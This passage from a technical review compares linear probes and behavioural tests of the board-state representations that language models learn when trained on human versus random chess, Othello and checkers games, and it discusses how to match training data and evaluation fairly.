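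*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) reports a more extreme case in chess, where an opponent chose whichever legal move most increased a board probe's error. The probe's error rose, but a model trained on Lichess games made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over in only about 6% of games against this opponent, compared with 10.7% against one that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state decoded by the probe has little influence on the model's moves. Whether or not they are right, the probe's errors poorly predicted the model's errors.

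Testing the original probe on the new games is still useful. The game model's later layers keep their weights when the games change, so they may be unable to use a board that earlier layers store in a new form. A retrained probe would miss this problem. Reporting scores for both probes takes little extra compute, because only the probe is retrained.

### Twenty random moves

Karvonen tested Chess-GPT on unfamiliar games, but he measured how well it played rather than how well a probe could recover the board state. His two Lichess models played Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Half of the tests used normal openings, and the other half began each game with 20 random moves, presumably ten for each side. Each figure in the table comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

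| | 16 layers, normal start (%) | 16 layers, random start (%) | 8 layers, normal start (%) | 8 layers, random start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 69.6 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 15.7 |
| Skill vector added | 72.3 | 43.2 | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| Skill vector subtracted | 11.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The random start cut the larger model's win rate by more than three-quarters. In a second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that this happened because Chess-GPT learned to predict moves, not to win. Players who open with 20 random moves are probably weak, so a good prediction is that they will keep playing badly. The model could therefore play badly without having lost track of the pieces.

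He tested this with the skill probe, which he had fitted on ordinary human games. It labelled 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill. This fits the explanation, but the probe has only two labels, so it has to assign one of them even to activations unlike any in its training data.

The skill vector is stronger evidence. To make it, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. He then added a multiple of the result to the activations at every character:

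x′ = x + αv

The vector v is the same in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces stand in a particular game. The better moves that raise the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% must therefore rely on board information the model already had. The best setting for the 16-layer model added the vector at layers 11 to 15, around and after the layer where the board probe is most accurate, so the vector is unlikely to have mainly helped the model compute the board.

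After a normal start, adding the vector raised the win rate by only 2.7 points, so it doesn't improve the model's play in general. Subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%, below the rate after a random start. A shift towards weak play is therefore large enough to explain the whole fall in win rate after random openings, although the subtraction covered layers 1 to 15 and may also have disturbed the model's representation of the board.

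Adding the vector restored half of the lost win rate. The result is similar on the Elo scale, where a win rate of p corresponds to a rating difference of

400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The larger model falls from 144 points above its opponent to 279 below. The vector brings it back to 48 below, recovering about 55% of the loss. *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* leaves the cause of the remaining loss open. The model may generalise poorly to such games, or a less crude edit might recover more of its ability.

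Part of the loss could also come from strategy. A model can track the pieces exactly and predict moves as if for a strong player, yet still play worse because it hasn't learned what works in strange positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that on unusual boards its network still made mostly legal moves but agreed with Stockfish's first choice much less often. The paper has no board probes, so it supports the distinction between rules and strategy but doesn't show how well a network tracks the board.

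### A control with Stockfish

A reader suggested to Karvonen that random openings might push results towards even, whoever is playing. That couldn't explain a win rate as low as 16.7%, but random positions might distort results in other ways. Karvonen therefore had two levels of Stockfish play each other, with 5,000 games per condition and a margin of error of about one percentage point.

| Random opening moves | Level 2 against level 0: win rate of level 2 (%) | Level 15 against level 9: win rate of level 15 (%) |
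|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2 | 65.5 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| 40 | 77.9 | 67.5 |

Karvonen thought the match between levels 2 and 0 was closest to Chess-GPT's situation, and 20 random moves made no difference in that match. The stronger pair showed a rise of 7 points. He noted that the higher level always played White, and that a random position may favour the side to move first.

The control makes it unlikely that random positions alone cause Chess-GPT's collapse. However, it can't distinguish between Chess-GPT losing track of the board and imitating weak players. Stockfish receives the exact position, while Chess-GPT has to reconstruct it from a list of moves. Stockfish also tries to win however badly the game began, which isn't true of Chess-GPT.

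The same reader asked how confident the board probe was after 20 random moves and whether its confidence recovered later in the game. Karvonen's reply covered only the Stockfish matches, and neither his second post nor his paper gives a board-probe score for games with random starts. The 16-layer model's 99.6% score comes from ordinary games. Karvonen checked that over 98% of the edited models' moves were still legal, but at 98% per move, with independent errors, a model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in only 45% of games.

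Measuring the board score with both kinds of probe would separate most of the explanations:

| What happens after the random moves | Carried-over probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model loses track of the pieces | falls | falls |
| The model stores the board in a different form | falls | stays high |
| The model tracks the board but predicts weak moves | stays high | stays high |

### Networks trained on human games and tested on random ones

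Later work gives an indirect reason to expect that Chess-GPT's internal representation of the board stays largely intact after 20 random moves. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on about 10 million Lichess games to output the position after every move, so they needed no probe to read the board. A position counts as correct only if all 75 of its labels are right: the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters.

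They tested the networks on human games and on random games. Random games average about 328 moves, compared with 69 for human games, so they also made a version of the random test with the same lengths as the human games. The table gives the results for their Transformers, the type of network GPT models use.

| Weights (millions) | Human games (%) | Random games, same lengths (%) | Fall (points) |
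|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 26.69 | 12.38 | 14.3 |
| 7.8 | 74.44 | 39.10 | 35.3 |
| 18.1 | 99.86 | 92.51 | 7.4 |
| 36.7 | 99.96 | 97.38 | 2.6 |

The two largest networks score almost the same on human games but differ by 5 points on random games, so a test on human games alone would hide most of the difference. Unfamiliar moves can't explain the lower scores on random games, since every move in the random test also occurs somewhere in the training games. Memorised openings can't explain the high scores on human games either, because the largest Transformer still got 99.95% of positions right when Walker and Lyons left out every sequence of moves that also appeared in training.

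Over the first 20 steps of the random games, this network's positions were 99.99% correct. Its accuracy fell to 89.75% between steps 80 and 100, and averaged 72.93% over the full-length games. Some of that loss came from errors in the move counters, as the 64 squares alone were all correct in 81.25% of positions. So a network trained on human games can track the board almost perfectly through a random opening. But Walker and Lyons gave their network the true board at every step of training, while Chess-GPT was trained only on the moves and may have learned a less general method.

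Their results fill the top row of the grid, which covers a network trained on human games. Without results from a network trained on random games, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar play and how much from harder boards.

### The missing half of the grid

Balogh and Jelasity come closer to a full grid, with chess models trained on random, engine and human games. The models share the same design, with 12 layers and 86 million weights, and each went through its training games three times. For each model trained only to predict the next part of a move, they fitted a linear probe to the last layer, using colour labels and 50,000 games from the model's own training set. They tested each probe on new games, apparently of the same kind as the model's training games. The last column excludes empty squares that the probe correctly classifies as empty.

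| Training games | Number of games | All squares (%) | Squares with pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 500,000 | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| Human (Millionbase) | 500,000 | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| Random | 2 million | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| Random | 10 million | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| Engine (Stockfish) | 8 million | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| Human (Lichess) | 16 million | 97.0 | 91.8 |

With 500,000 training games each, the model trained on human games leads by 6 points, the opposite of the Othello ranking. The equal number of games makes this a better match than the championship comparison, even though the random games are longer and contain 29% more moves. But each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, so the lead could come from easier boards in the human games. Walker and Lyons's smallest Transformer lost 8 points of per-label accuracy when they moved it from human games to random games of the same lengths.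 If the Millionbase model lost as much, it would score about 82% on random games, below the 84.2% scored by the model trained on them.

Balogh and Jelasity also gave their Lichess model random openings, but they measured how often it broke the rules and didn't report probe scores. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model broke the rules in 10.7% of games that began with moves from its training data. After 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves, the rate was 24.4%, 36.0% and 49.5%. When the opponent instead played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, the rate was 28.7% after openings from the training data, 20.3% after 20 random moves and 35.1% after 60.

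The test against the second opponent is more like Karvonen's experiment, where purposeful play follows the random opening. The fall to 20.3% doesn't prove that the model tracked those boards better. After ordinary openings, most of its failures against this opponent were false predictions that the game had ended, which it could have learned to make from the many Lichess games that stop when a player resigns. Random openings may have made that prediction less common.

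A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports board-probe scores for all four combinations of training and test games (human or random). One may exist, but the works described here lack scores for at least two of the combinations. The 2022 Othello comparison can't fill these gaps because its test games are unstated.

Balogh and Jelasity have released their models, data and code, so most of the work is already done. Their two models trained on 500,000 games would be the best pair to start with. Training probes for each model on each source of games, then testing every probe on both sources, would give eight scores, four with a probe trained on the same source as the test games and four with a probe trained on the other source. Each kind of test game would also need its own floor. Testing the same probes on games with 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves could then show whether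 the board score falls gradually or only once the opening is very unlike human play.

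## Unequal data and training: CheckersGPT and seven language models on Othello

Joshi and colleagues had about 700 random checkers games for every human one. In Othello the ratio was 178 to 1, and the model with more games had clearly better probe scores, but in checkers the two best scores were almost the same. The two checkers networks also trained for the same number of steps, so the human-game network trained on each of its games thousands of times and the random-game network only a few times.

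### Equal steps on very different amounts of data

Joshi and colleagues report probe scores for networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers trained on human games, and for one 8-layer network trained on random games. The 8-layer networks have 25 million weights. Each training run took 600,000 steps, and each step used 100 sequences of up to 399 characters, so every network processed 60 million sequences. Holding out 1% of each collection for testing left about 22,400 human games and 15.8 million random ones for training. If each sequence holds one game, the number of passes through the data is

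passes = steps × sequences per step / games

That gives about 2,700 passes through the human games and 3.8 through the random ones.

A network that sees the same game 2,700 times can lower its loss by memorising the game instead of learning the rules. The human collection has at most 9 million characters, so the 8-layer network has almost three weights per character. Joshi and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, but not dropout, which makes memorising harder. They monitored the loss on training and test games but published no values, so it is unclear how much the network memorised.

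Studies of ordinary language models show that repeated data is worth less than new data. In the experiments of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), networks processed the same total number of tokens, the units of text a model reads. Those with less distinct text, and therefore more passes, had consistently higher loss. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the same framework and writes the total as D = U × E, where U is the number of distinct tokens and E the number of passes. The framework replaces D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

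D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

R is the number of repeats, E − 1, and R* sets how quickly repeats become less useful. With an illustrative R* of 15, the checkers run on human games would be equivalent to training on about 360,000 distinct games, and the run on random games to about 56 million, even though both runs took the same number of steps. These figures only show the direction of the effect. The formula describes ordinary text, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* notes that it badly underestimates the loss of networks that get worse partway through training, such as those trained for 44 passes.

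Training for the same number of steps can also put the network with more data at a disadvantage, because it may need longer to finish learning. Learning can finish abruptly, as it did in the networks trained on human games. At several points in training, Joshi and colleagues had each network generate 100 games. They measured the number of legal moves before the first error and the share of games with no errors.

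| Training steps | 8 layers: legal moves | 8 layers: valid games | 4 layers: legal moves | 4 layers: valid games | 2 layers: legal moves | 2 layers: valid games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 189 | 0% | 152 | 0% | 125 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3,913 | 54% | 3,735 | 54% | 1 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 4,576 | 91% | 4,553 | 84% | 7 | 0% |
| 300,000 | 4,733 | 99% | 4,551 | 90% | 367 | 6% |
| 600,000 | 4,808 | 100% | 4,802 | 100% | 4,693 | 93% |

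The 2-layer network appeared to have failed after 300,000 steps, but after 600,000 it generated almost as many legal moves as the larger networks. A researcher who stopped every run at 300,000 steps would have concluded that two layers are too few for checkers. The 1-layer network never produced a valid game.

### Why so few valid games from random training?

The 8-layer network trained on random games did far worse at generating games. The paper gives the network's number of valid moves after 600,000 steps only as "in ranges of 100".

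Part of the difference could come from the scoring, since one wrong character makes a whole game invalid. The 8-layer network trained on human games generated about 48 legal moves per game. If errors are independent, a network with 99% legal moves would complete 62% of games of that length without an error, and one with 95% would complete 8.5%. The paper's main text describes the 4-layer and 8-layer networks as generating 90% and 99% "legal moves", but these are the shares of fully valid games after 300,000 steps. A 99% score for whole games implies that about 2 moves in 10,000 are illegal.

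Li and colleagues tested their Othello models on real games, so an error at one step didn't affect the next. In the checkers test, the network continued from its own earlier moves, so it could drift into positions unlike those in its training games.

But a harsh score can't explain the low number of legal moves. If the figure of about 100 is the total for 100 generated games, as in the table, the network made about one legal move per game. If each move is independently legal with probability q, the expected number of legal moves before the first error is q / (1 − q), so an average of one means only half the moves were legal. A total nearer 300 would mean three-quarters were legal. The network trained on human games had already generated 189 legal moves after 500 steps.

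This is hard to reconcile with results from Othello, where even a one-layer network trained on random play predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Checkers has only seven possible first moves, and a network that has processed 60 million sequences should have learned them along with most of the replies. Joshi and colleagues found training on random games much less stable, and they list the failure to generate valid random games as a limitation. Unstable training may fully explain the failure. It is also possible that the checking program rejected legal moves because the generated text was not in the format it accepts. Either way, the result is only weak evidence that a network learns less about the rules of checkers from random games.

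The model trained on human games could have earned its perfect score by copying 100 valid games from its training data, which it had ample opportunity to memorize over 2,700 passes. Karvonen ruled out copying in chess by comparing sampled games with the training set, but Joshi and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Similar probe scores in checkers

Comparing the same two networks by probe score gives a very different result. Joshi and colleagues fitted linear probes with relative labels for each of the 32 playable squares, using the activations at the last character before each move. The table shows the percentage of squares the probes classified correctly on the 8-layer networks.

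| Layer | Untrained | Human games | Random games | Random minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 73.8 | −4.5 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 80.2 | 74.1 | −6.1 |
| 3 | 75.4 | 80.6 | 74.9 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 81.2 | 80.2 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 87.0 | +4.7 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 87.2 | +1.9 |
| 7 | 75.6 | 86.6 | 86.5 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 83.5 | −1.3 |

At each network's best layer, probe accuracy is 87.2% for the network trained on random games and 86.6% for the one trained on human games. The probes misclassify slightly more than 4 of the 32 squares on both, compared with almost 8 on the untrained network. Accuracy is higher for the network trained on human games in six of the eight layers, so a comparison at a fixed layer can favour human games by as much as 6.1 points or random games by as much as 4.7. With one network of each kind, the 0.6-point difference between the best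 layers could easily come from chance in training.

Joshi and colleagues describe the two scores as comparable and call this surprising, given how few legal moves the second network generated. The smaller networks are further evidence of the mismatch. The 4-layer network trained on human games has a best probe score of 80.0%, only about 4 points above its untrained baseline, yet all of its generated games were valid. The 2-layer network has a probe score of 79.2%, less than 3 points above the baseline, and 93% of its games were valid. Both generate far better games than the network with the 87.2% probe score. They may have memorised games or compute legal moves from information that a linear probe for the board can't detect.

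The labels also don't distinguish ordinary pieces from kings, which are pieces that have reached the far side of the board and can move backwards. They only mark each square as holding the player's own piece, holding the opponent's piece or empty. A network could score 100% on these labels without representing which pieces are kings, which it would need to determine all the legal moves.

The paper gives a 50/50 split between training and test data for the probes but doesn't specify which games were used. Like the Othello paper, it reports only one row of scores for the untrained 8-layer network, which suggests that the probes all used the same set of games. The scores in layers 1 to 3 are weak evidence against this. There, the network trained on random games scores below the untrained one, which could happen if its probes used random games with harder boards. But the 1-layer network trained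 on human games also scores below its untrained baseline, 72.6% against 76.1%, so training alone can make a board harder for a probe to read.

As in Othello, testing both networks on the same data would disadvantage one of them, while testing each on its own data could produce the near-tie even if the networks really differ. Joshi and colleagues cut the random games to between 100 and 400 characters to match the lengths of the human games. This removes one possible source of unequal difficulty, but it doesn't equalise the number of captures, which determines how many squares are empty.

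### More games or more steps?

The checkers result seems to count against the idea that the championship Othello model scored lower because it had too few games, since a much larger gap in the number of games made almost no difference to the best probe score. Chess results, however, suggest that having too few games can lower the score. For the random-games networks of Balogh and Jelasity, going from 500,000 to 10 million training games raised probe accuracy by 11.3 points, from 84.2% to 95.5%. Both collections come from the same source and average about 97 moves per game, so easier test boards are unlikely to explain the increase. The gap between the two Othello models was 7.7 points, but this isn't on the same scale as the chess figure because the games and probes differ.

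The number of training steps may explain why the two findings differ. Balogh and Jelasity kept the number of passes at three, so networks with more games also trained for longer. At 512 games per step, training took about 2,900 steps on the smallest random set and 58,600 on the largest. The probe score in chess rose as the number of games and the number of steps both increased by a factor of 20, while in checkers the number of steps stayed the same and the score barely changed.

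This pattern is consistent with training steps mattering more than distinct games, at least for linear probe scores. It is far from proof, because the checkers comparison also changes the source of the games and perhaps the test games. Training the chess network for 60 passes on 500,000 random games would give it as many steps as the network with 10 million games. If its score rose to about 95%, the small number of distinct games was not the main limit. If it stayed near 84%, the network would need more distinct games, not longer training on a small collection.

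### Equal numbers of Othello games

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yuan and Søgaard, compares networks trained on championship games with networks trained on the same number of random games, a comparison the 2022 Othello paper lacked. They trained seven kinds of language model (GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5) to predict Othello moves. They report results by task, by whether the network was first trained on ordinary text, and by the number of Othello games. The work was a workshop poster at ICLR 2025, although its header calls it a conference paper.

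The 2022 ranking reverses when the training sets are the same size. With 20,000 training games from each source, the networks trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves in all 14 comparisons. GPT-2, for instance, made 17.7% illegal moves after training on championship games and 26.8% after training on random ones. With 2,000 games, the championship networks did better in 13 of the 14. The networks trained on random games did better overall only with the full collections, where the random set is far larger, and their illegal-move rates were then below 0.1%.

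The 14 comparisons aren't fully independent, since they reuse the same two collections of games, but they show that the result isn't limited to one network design. They also make human play itself an unlikely cause of the championship model's 5.17% rate of illegal moves in 2022, because training on human games gives a lower rate than training on the same number of random games. The lower rate that Li and colleagues found for the model trained on random games is probably due mostly or entirely to its much larger collection.

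However, Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on held-out games from its own collection. In championship games, a network can predict a popular reply without working out which other moves are legal. This shortcut doesn't work in random games.

A rough calculation shows how common the shortcut would have to be. Let c be the share of positions where a popular reply gives the network a legal move without any knowledge of the rules, and let e be its rate of illegal moves everywhere else:

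illegal-move rate = (1 − c) × e

If e is 26.8% for both GPT-2 networks, a c of 34%, or about 20 moves in a full Othello game, is enough to produce the championship network's 17.7%. Exact repeats of openings may not last 20 moves in a collection of 20,000 games, but a network can also recognise popular replies in positions it hasn't seen before. The reversal could therefore come entirely from predictable moves, with no difference in how well the networks know the rules.

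The reversal also seems to shrink as the collections grow. In chess, with 500,000 games from each source, Balogh and Jelasity found almost the same share of legal moves for human and random training, 96.4% and 96.3%. One explanation is that networks trained on human games get a quick start from popular moves, while networks trained on random games have to learn the rules and catch up once they have enough examples. The evidence for this explanation comes from two board games and several network designs, so the explanation needs to be tested within one game. The illegal-move rates also don't show whether the probe scores would reverse.

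### Comparing representations without a probe

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a shared representation of the board without training a supervised probe on the contents of the squares. Two networks can hold the same information in differently arranged activations, so the researchers aligned the networks' internal representations by finding a transformation from one to the other, and then measured how similar the aligned representations were.

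In a common form of the method, X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same items, and the transformation is a rotation W (possibly with a reflection):

minimise ‖WX − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W preserves all distances between points, so the transformation can rotate one network's representation but can't stretch it to create a match. Unsupervised versions work without labels for which item in X corresponds to which in Y. They adjust W until the rotated points, as a group, are hard to distinguish from the other network's points, then pair the nearest ones.

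The method does not use the correct boards, so it avoids the problem of a probe that computes the board itself. The paper's abstract reports accuracies of up to 99%, but the highest value in its table of alignment results is 97.2. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the networks learned the layout of the Othello board.

Two networks can be highly similar without either representing the board accurately. If both ignored every flip, they could match perfectly but would get only about 80% of squares right on random games.

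The networks in the alignment experiment trained on 20,000 games. With that much training data, between 17.7% and 26.8% of GPT-2's moves were illegal. Networks that make illegal moves this often can still have very similar representations, so the similarity probably reflects simpler facts, such as which squares are close together or which moves tend to follow one another. The experiment also lacks an untrained-model baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 97.2 depends on training.

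A low alignment score between a network trained on human games and one trained on random games also wouldn't show which one represents the board more accurately. A researcher would have to compare each network's representation with the true board, which again requires labels.

### What should be equal?

A comparison of two collections of games can hold several quantities equal, but usually not all of them.

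| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Number of games | Length of the games, number of distinct positions |
| Distinct positions | Number of games, variety of the positions |
| Tokens processed | Number of passes through the data |
| Training steps | Number of passes, how close each network is to its best result |
| Loss | What the network has learned in order to reach it |

*MetaOthello* (2026) compares versions of Othello with different rules and matches its networks' training carefully. The networks for single versions share the same design, and each trained for 250 passes on 20 million games of at most 60 moves. The networks that learned two versions at once trained on 40 million games, 20 million from each. This kept the number of games per version and the number of passes equal, but doubled the total amount of training. Keeping the total equal would have meant halving the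 training on each version. *MetaOthello* also uses a specially designed performance measure, because ordinary scores aren't comparable between different rules.

Human and random games are harder to match. In the chess experiment with 500,000 games from each source, Balogh and Jelasity kept the number of games, passes over the data and training steps equal. But the random games are longer, so the random collection has 98 million tokens and the human collection has 76 million. Cutting the random collection to about 388,000 games would equalise the tokens, but the network trained on it would then take 22% fewer steps in three passes.

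Matching datasets by the number of distinct positions changes the number of games, because human openings repeat. In an invented example, 1,000 human games of 60 moves share 50 openings of 12 moves and never coincide afterwards. They contain 50 × 12 + 1,000 × 48 = 48,600 distinct positions. Reaching 60,000, the total for 1,000 games with no repeated positions, would take almost 240 more human games. Even then, the human positions would cover a narrower range of play, because positions that differ by a single disc count as distinct.

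Trimming the larger collection to the size of the smaller one, as Yuan and Søgaard did, is the simplest option for Othello. Most Othello games have about the same length, so trimming makes the numbers of games, passes, steps and tokens nearly equal. But it only shows which source is better for small collections, and random games are easy to generate in any quantity. Someone deciding how to train a network may reasonably want to know how training on 20 million random games compares with training on every human game on record. That comparison doesn't show whether a network learns more from a human game than from a random one. Results at several sizes help with both questions, because they show where the ranking changes.

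Matching networks by loss doesn't ensure that they have learned their tasks equally well, because the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the moves are. Balogh and Jelasity report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely options the network is choosing between. With 500,000 games each, the perplexity was 5.95 for random games and 3.13 for human games, even though the share of legal moves was almost the same. The network trained on random games could never reach 3.13, because even a network that knows the rules perfectly can't predict which legal move will be chosen at random.

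Perplexity is a poor guide to how often a network makes illegal moves, even among networks trained on random games. From the network trained on 500,000 games to the one trained on 10 million, perplexity fell only from 5.95 to 5.76, while the share of illegal moves fell from 3.7% to 0.14%. The network trained on 2 million games had a slightly lower perplexity (5.71) than the one trained on 10 million, but made six times as many illegal moves.

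The difference between the two kinds of games is clearest in a simplified Othello position with ten legal moves. In random play, the lowest possible loss is ln 10, or 2.30. In human play, suppose that players choose one popular move 70% of the time and share the other 30% equally among the remaining nine. A network could then give the popular move 30% and spread the other 70% evenly over the 59 other squares in the vocabulary. Its average loss would be

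0.7 × ln(1 / 0.30) + 0.3 × ln(59 / 0.70) = 2.17

This loss is lower than the best possible loss on random play, and the network's most probable move is always legal. Yet the network assigns 59% of its probability to illegal moves and does not distinguish the other nine legal moves from the 50 illegal ones.

Subtracting the lowest possible loss from each network's loss would remove part of the problem. A program can compute that minimum for random play from the number of legal moves in each position, but the minimum for human play depends on how likely players are to choose each move, which nobody knows exactly. Even if both networks were equally far above their minimum, the excess loss of the one trained on random games would come mostly from misjudging which moves are legal, while the other's could come from misjudging which legal move a person would prefer.

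## Checking the ranking without probes: tests of what the models predict

A researcher can also compare game models by the moves they predict, without fitting a probe. The researcher then doesn't have to choose labels, a layer or a probe size, but the choice of test games still matters. The two methods can give different results. In checkers, two networks had almost equal probe scores although one generated far more legal moves.

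Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used prompts for an early test of this kind in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained networks on human chess games in a notation that gives each move's starting and ending squares, such as "f1b5". They then gave a network the first moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, and checked which ending square it predicted. If a white bishop is on f1 and the network predicts g1, it may have failed to track that the piece is a bishop. If it predicts g2, where White has a pawn, it may have failed to track the pawn.

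They note that this prompt partly mixes knowledge of the board with knowledge of strategy. So they added piece letters to some moves in training, then tested the network by prompting it with a letter alone. After "N", for example, it has to give the square of a knight that can move. With 200,000 training games, it always gave a legal starting square. All their games were played by people, so the results don't compare human games with synthetic ones.

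### Same board, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested both Othello models of Li and colleagues. They argue that checking one predicted move at a time can miss serious gaps. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

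The researchers therefore compare whole continuations. Let L(s) be the set of continuations that the rules allow after a sequence of moves s, and M(s) the set that the model allows. The model allows a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold ε. The compression test checks whether M(s₁) and M(s₂) are identical, as they should be, when two sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to the same board. A pair scores 0 if the researchers find any continuation that the model allows after one sequence but not the other.

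The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different boards. Let D be the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂, and D′ the corresponding set according to the model. Then

recall = |D ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |D|

precision = |D′ ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |D′|

where "\" means "but not in". Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

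A short Othello example illustrates both tests. The openings "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" produce the same board, with black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4 and white discs on C3 and E5. White has two legal moves, C5 and E3. A model passes the compression test if it allows the same continuations after both openings. The opening "C4, C3, F5" produces a different board, where White can play B4, C5, D6, F4 or F6. E3 is legal on the first board but not on this one, so it distinguishes the two boards and belongs to D. C5 is legal on both, so a continuation that begins with C5 can distinguish them only at a later move.

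### Scores for the two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues took their boards from 1,000 random games, set ε at 0.01 and sampled 30 continuations for each pair.

| Model | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ranking matches the one from the probes. Vafa and colleagues write that earlier measures showed the two models performing similarly, but the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues misclassified 9.4% of squares on the championship model and 1.7% on the synthetic one. The ranking also has the same weaknesses. The test uses the original two networks, so the championship model still had 178 times fewer training games, and the test positions resemble only the synthetic model's training data.

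The compression score of 0.00 may reflect only a low rate of disagreement. Boards that occur in two of 1,000 random games mostly come from openings, so each sampled continuation has about 50 moves left. A test with thirty continuations therefore covers about 1,500 moves, and a single disagreement fails it. If the model's predictions disagreed on only 0.3% of moves, independently, it would pass about 1% of the time. By the same reasoning, the random-games model's score of 0.98 is very strong, equivalent to about one disagreement in 75,000 moves.

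Vafa and colleagues also had each model play out games by its most probable moves, while a program sometimes replaced a move with a random legal one. When the program replaced 1% of moves, the championship model completed 66% of games without an illegal move, and the random-games model completed 99%. When it replaced 10%, the figures were 5% and 97%.

A modest error rate is enough to explain most of what Vafa and colleagues describe when they write that the championship model "fails immediately". At a replacement rate of 10%, the model chooses about 54 of the 60 moves itself. With the 5.17% rate of illegal moves that Li and colleagues measured, it would complete about 6% of such games (0.9483⁵⁴). When the program replaced half the moves, only 1% of games were valid. This implies a higher error rate of about 14% per move, although the estimate is rough because so few games succeeded.

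The championship model completed every game without replacements, which would be unlikely with a 5% error rate. A model that always plays its most probable move repeats the same game from the same start, so the perfect score may come from very few distinct games.

### Preference or ignorance?

The tests with replaced moves only require the model's most probable move to be legal. Compression and distinction depend on all the moves above the threshold, which puts a model trained on skilled play at a disadvantage. Skilled players rarely make terrible moves, so such a model should give those moves almost no probability even when they are legal, and this can lower its score even if it has learned the rules.

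In an invented Othello position with ten legal moves, strong players choose one of three moves 97% of the time and each of the other seven about 0.4% of the time. If a network has learned the rules and predicts the players perfectly, three moves pass the threshold at ε = 0.01 and all ten pass at ε = 0.001. The problem grows with the length of the continuation. If three of ten legal moves pass at each step, a random legal continuation of five moves has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of passing.

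The 1% threshold always separates legal moves from illegal ones for a perfect predictor of random play. Othello has only 60 squares to play on, so such a predictor gives every legal move a probability of at least 1/60, or 1.7%.

A network trained on human games can also fail the compression test even when its predictions are accurate. The next move in random play depends only on the board, but in human play the order of earlier moves can reveal something about the players, such as their skill, which chess models are known to estimate. Suppose a network gives E3 a probability of 1.5% after "C4, C3, D3" and 0.6% after "D3, C3, C4", which lead to the same board. It fails the test at ε = 0.01, even if both probabilities match how often people play E3 and the network represents the board identically in both cases.

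Changing the threshold can alter the scores substantially. Vafa and colleagues report this only for networks trained on routes through Manhattan, where some routes followed shortest paths and others took random turns.

| ε | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall | Random routes: compression | Random routes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
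| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A lower threshold lets in rare legal turns but eventually lets in illegal ones too. At the lowest threshold, the ranking by recall reverses. Vafa and colleagues correctly point out that no threshold gives either network good scores on every measure. But the size of the gap between purposeful and random training depends on the threshold, and they give no table of scores at different thresholds for Othello.

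R-precision, used by Toshniwal and colleagues, avoids a fixed threshold. If a piece has R legal destinations, they take the network's R most probable answers and calculate the share that are legal. A legal move with a probability of 0.01% then counts in the network's favour as long as illegal moves rank lower. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because training on human games does little to teach a network to rank illegal moves below legal moves that players never choose.

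### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold in their main test by using only the network's most probable move. They call a network sound if this move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. To find failures, they have the network play Black against a program that always makes legal moves. The strongest version of the program picks the move that leads the network to assign the most probability to illegal replies.

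Each network played 1,000 games that began with openings from its own training data. The table shows each network's probe scores and the share of its games in which it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted the end of the game.

| Training games | Probe accuracy (%) | Legal moves in ordinary test games (%) | Failures against random moves (%) | Failures against the strongest opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
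| Random, 500,000 | 84.2 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Human (Millionbase), 500,000 | 90.1 | 96.4 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8 | 99.1 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
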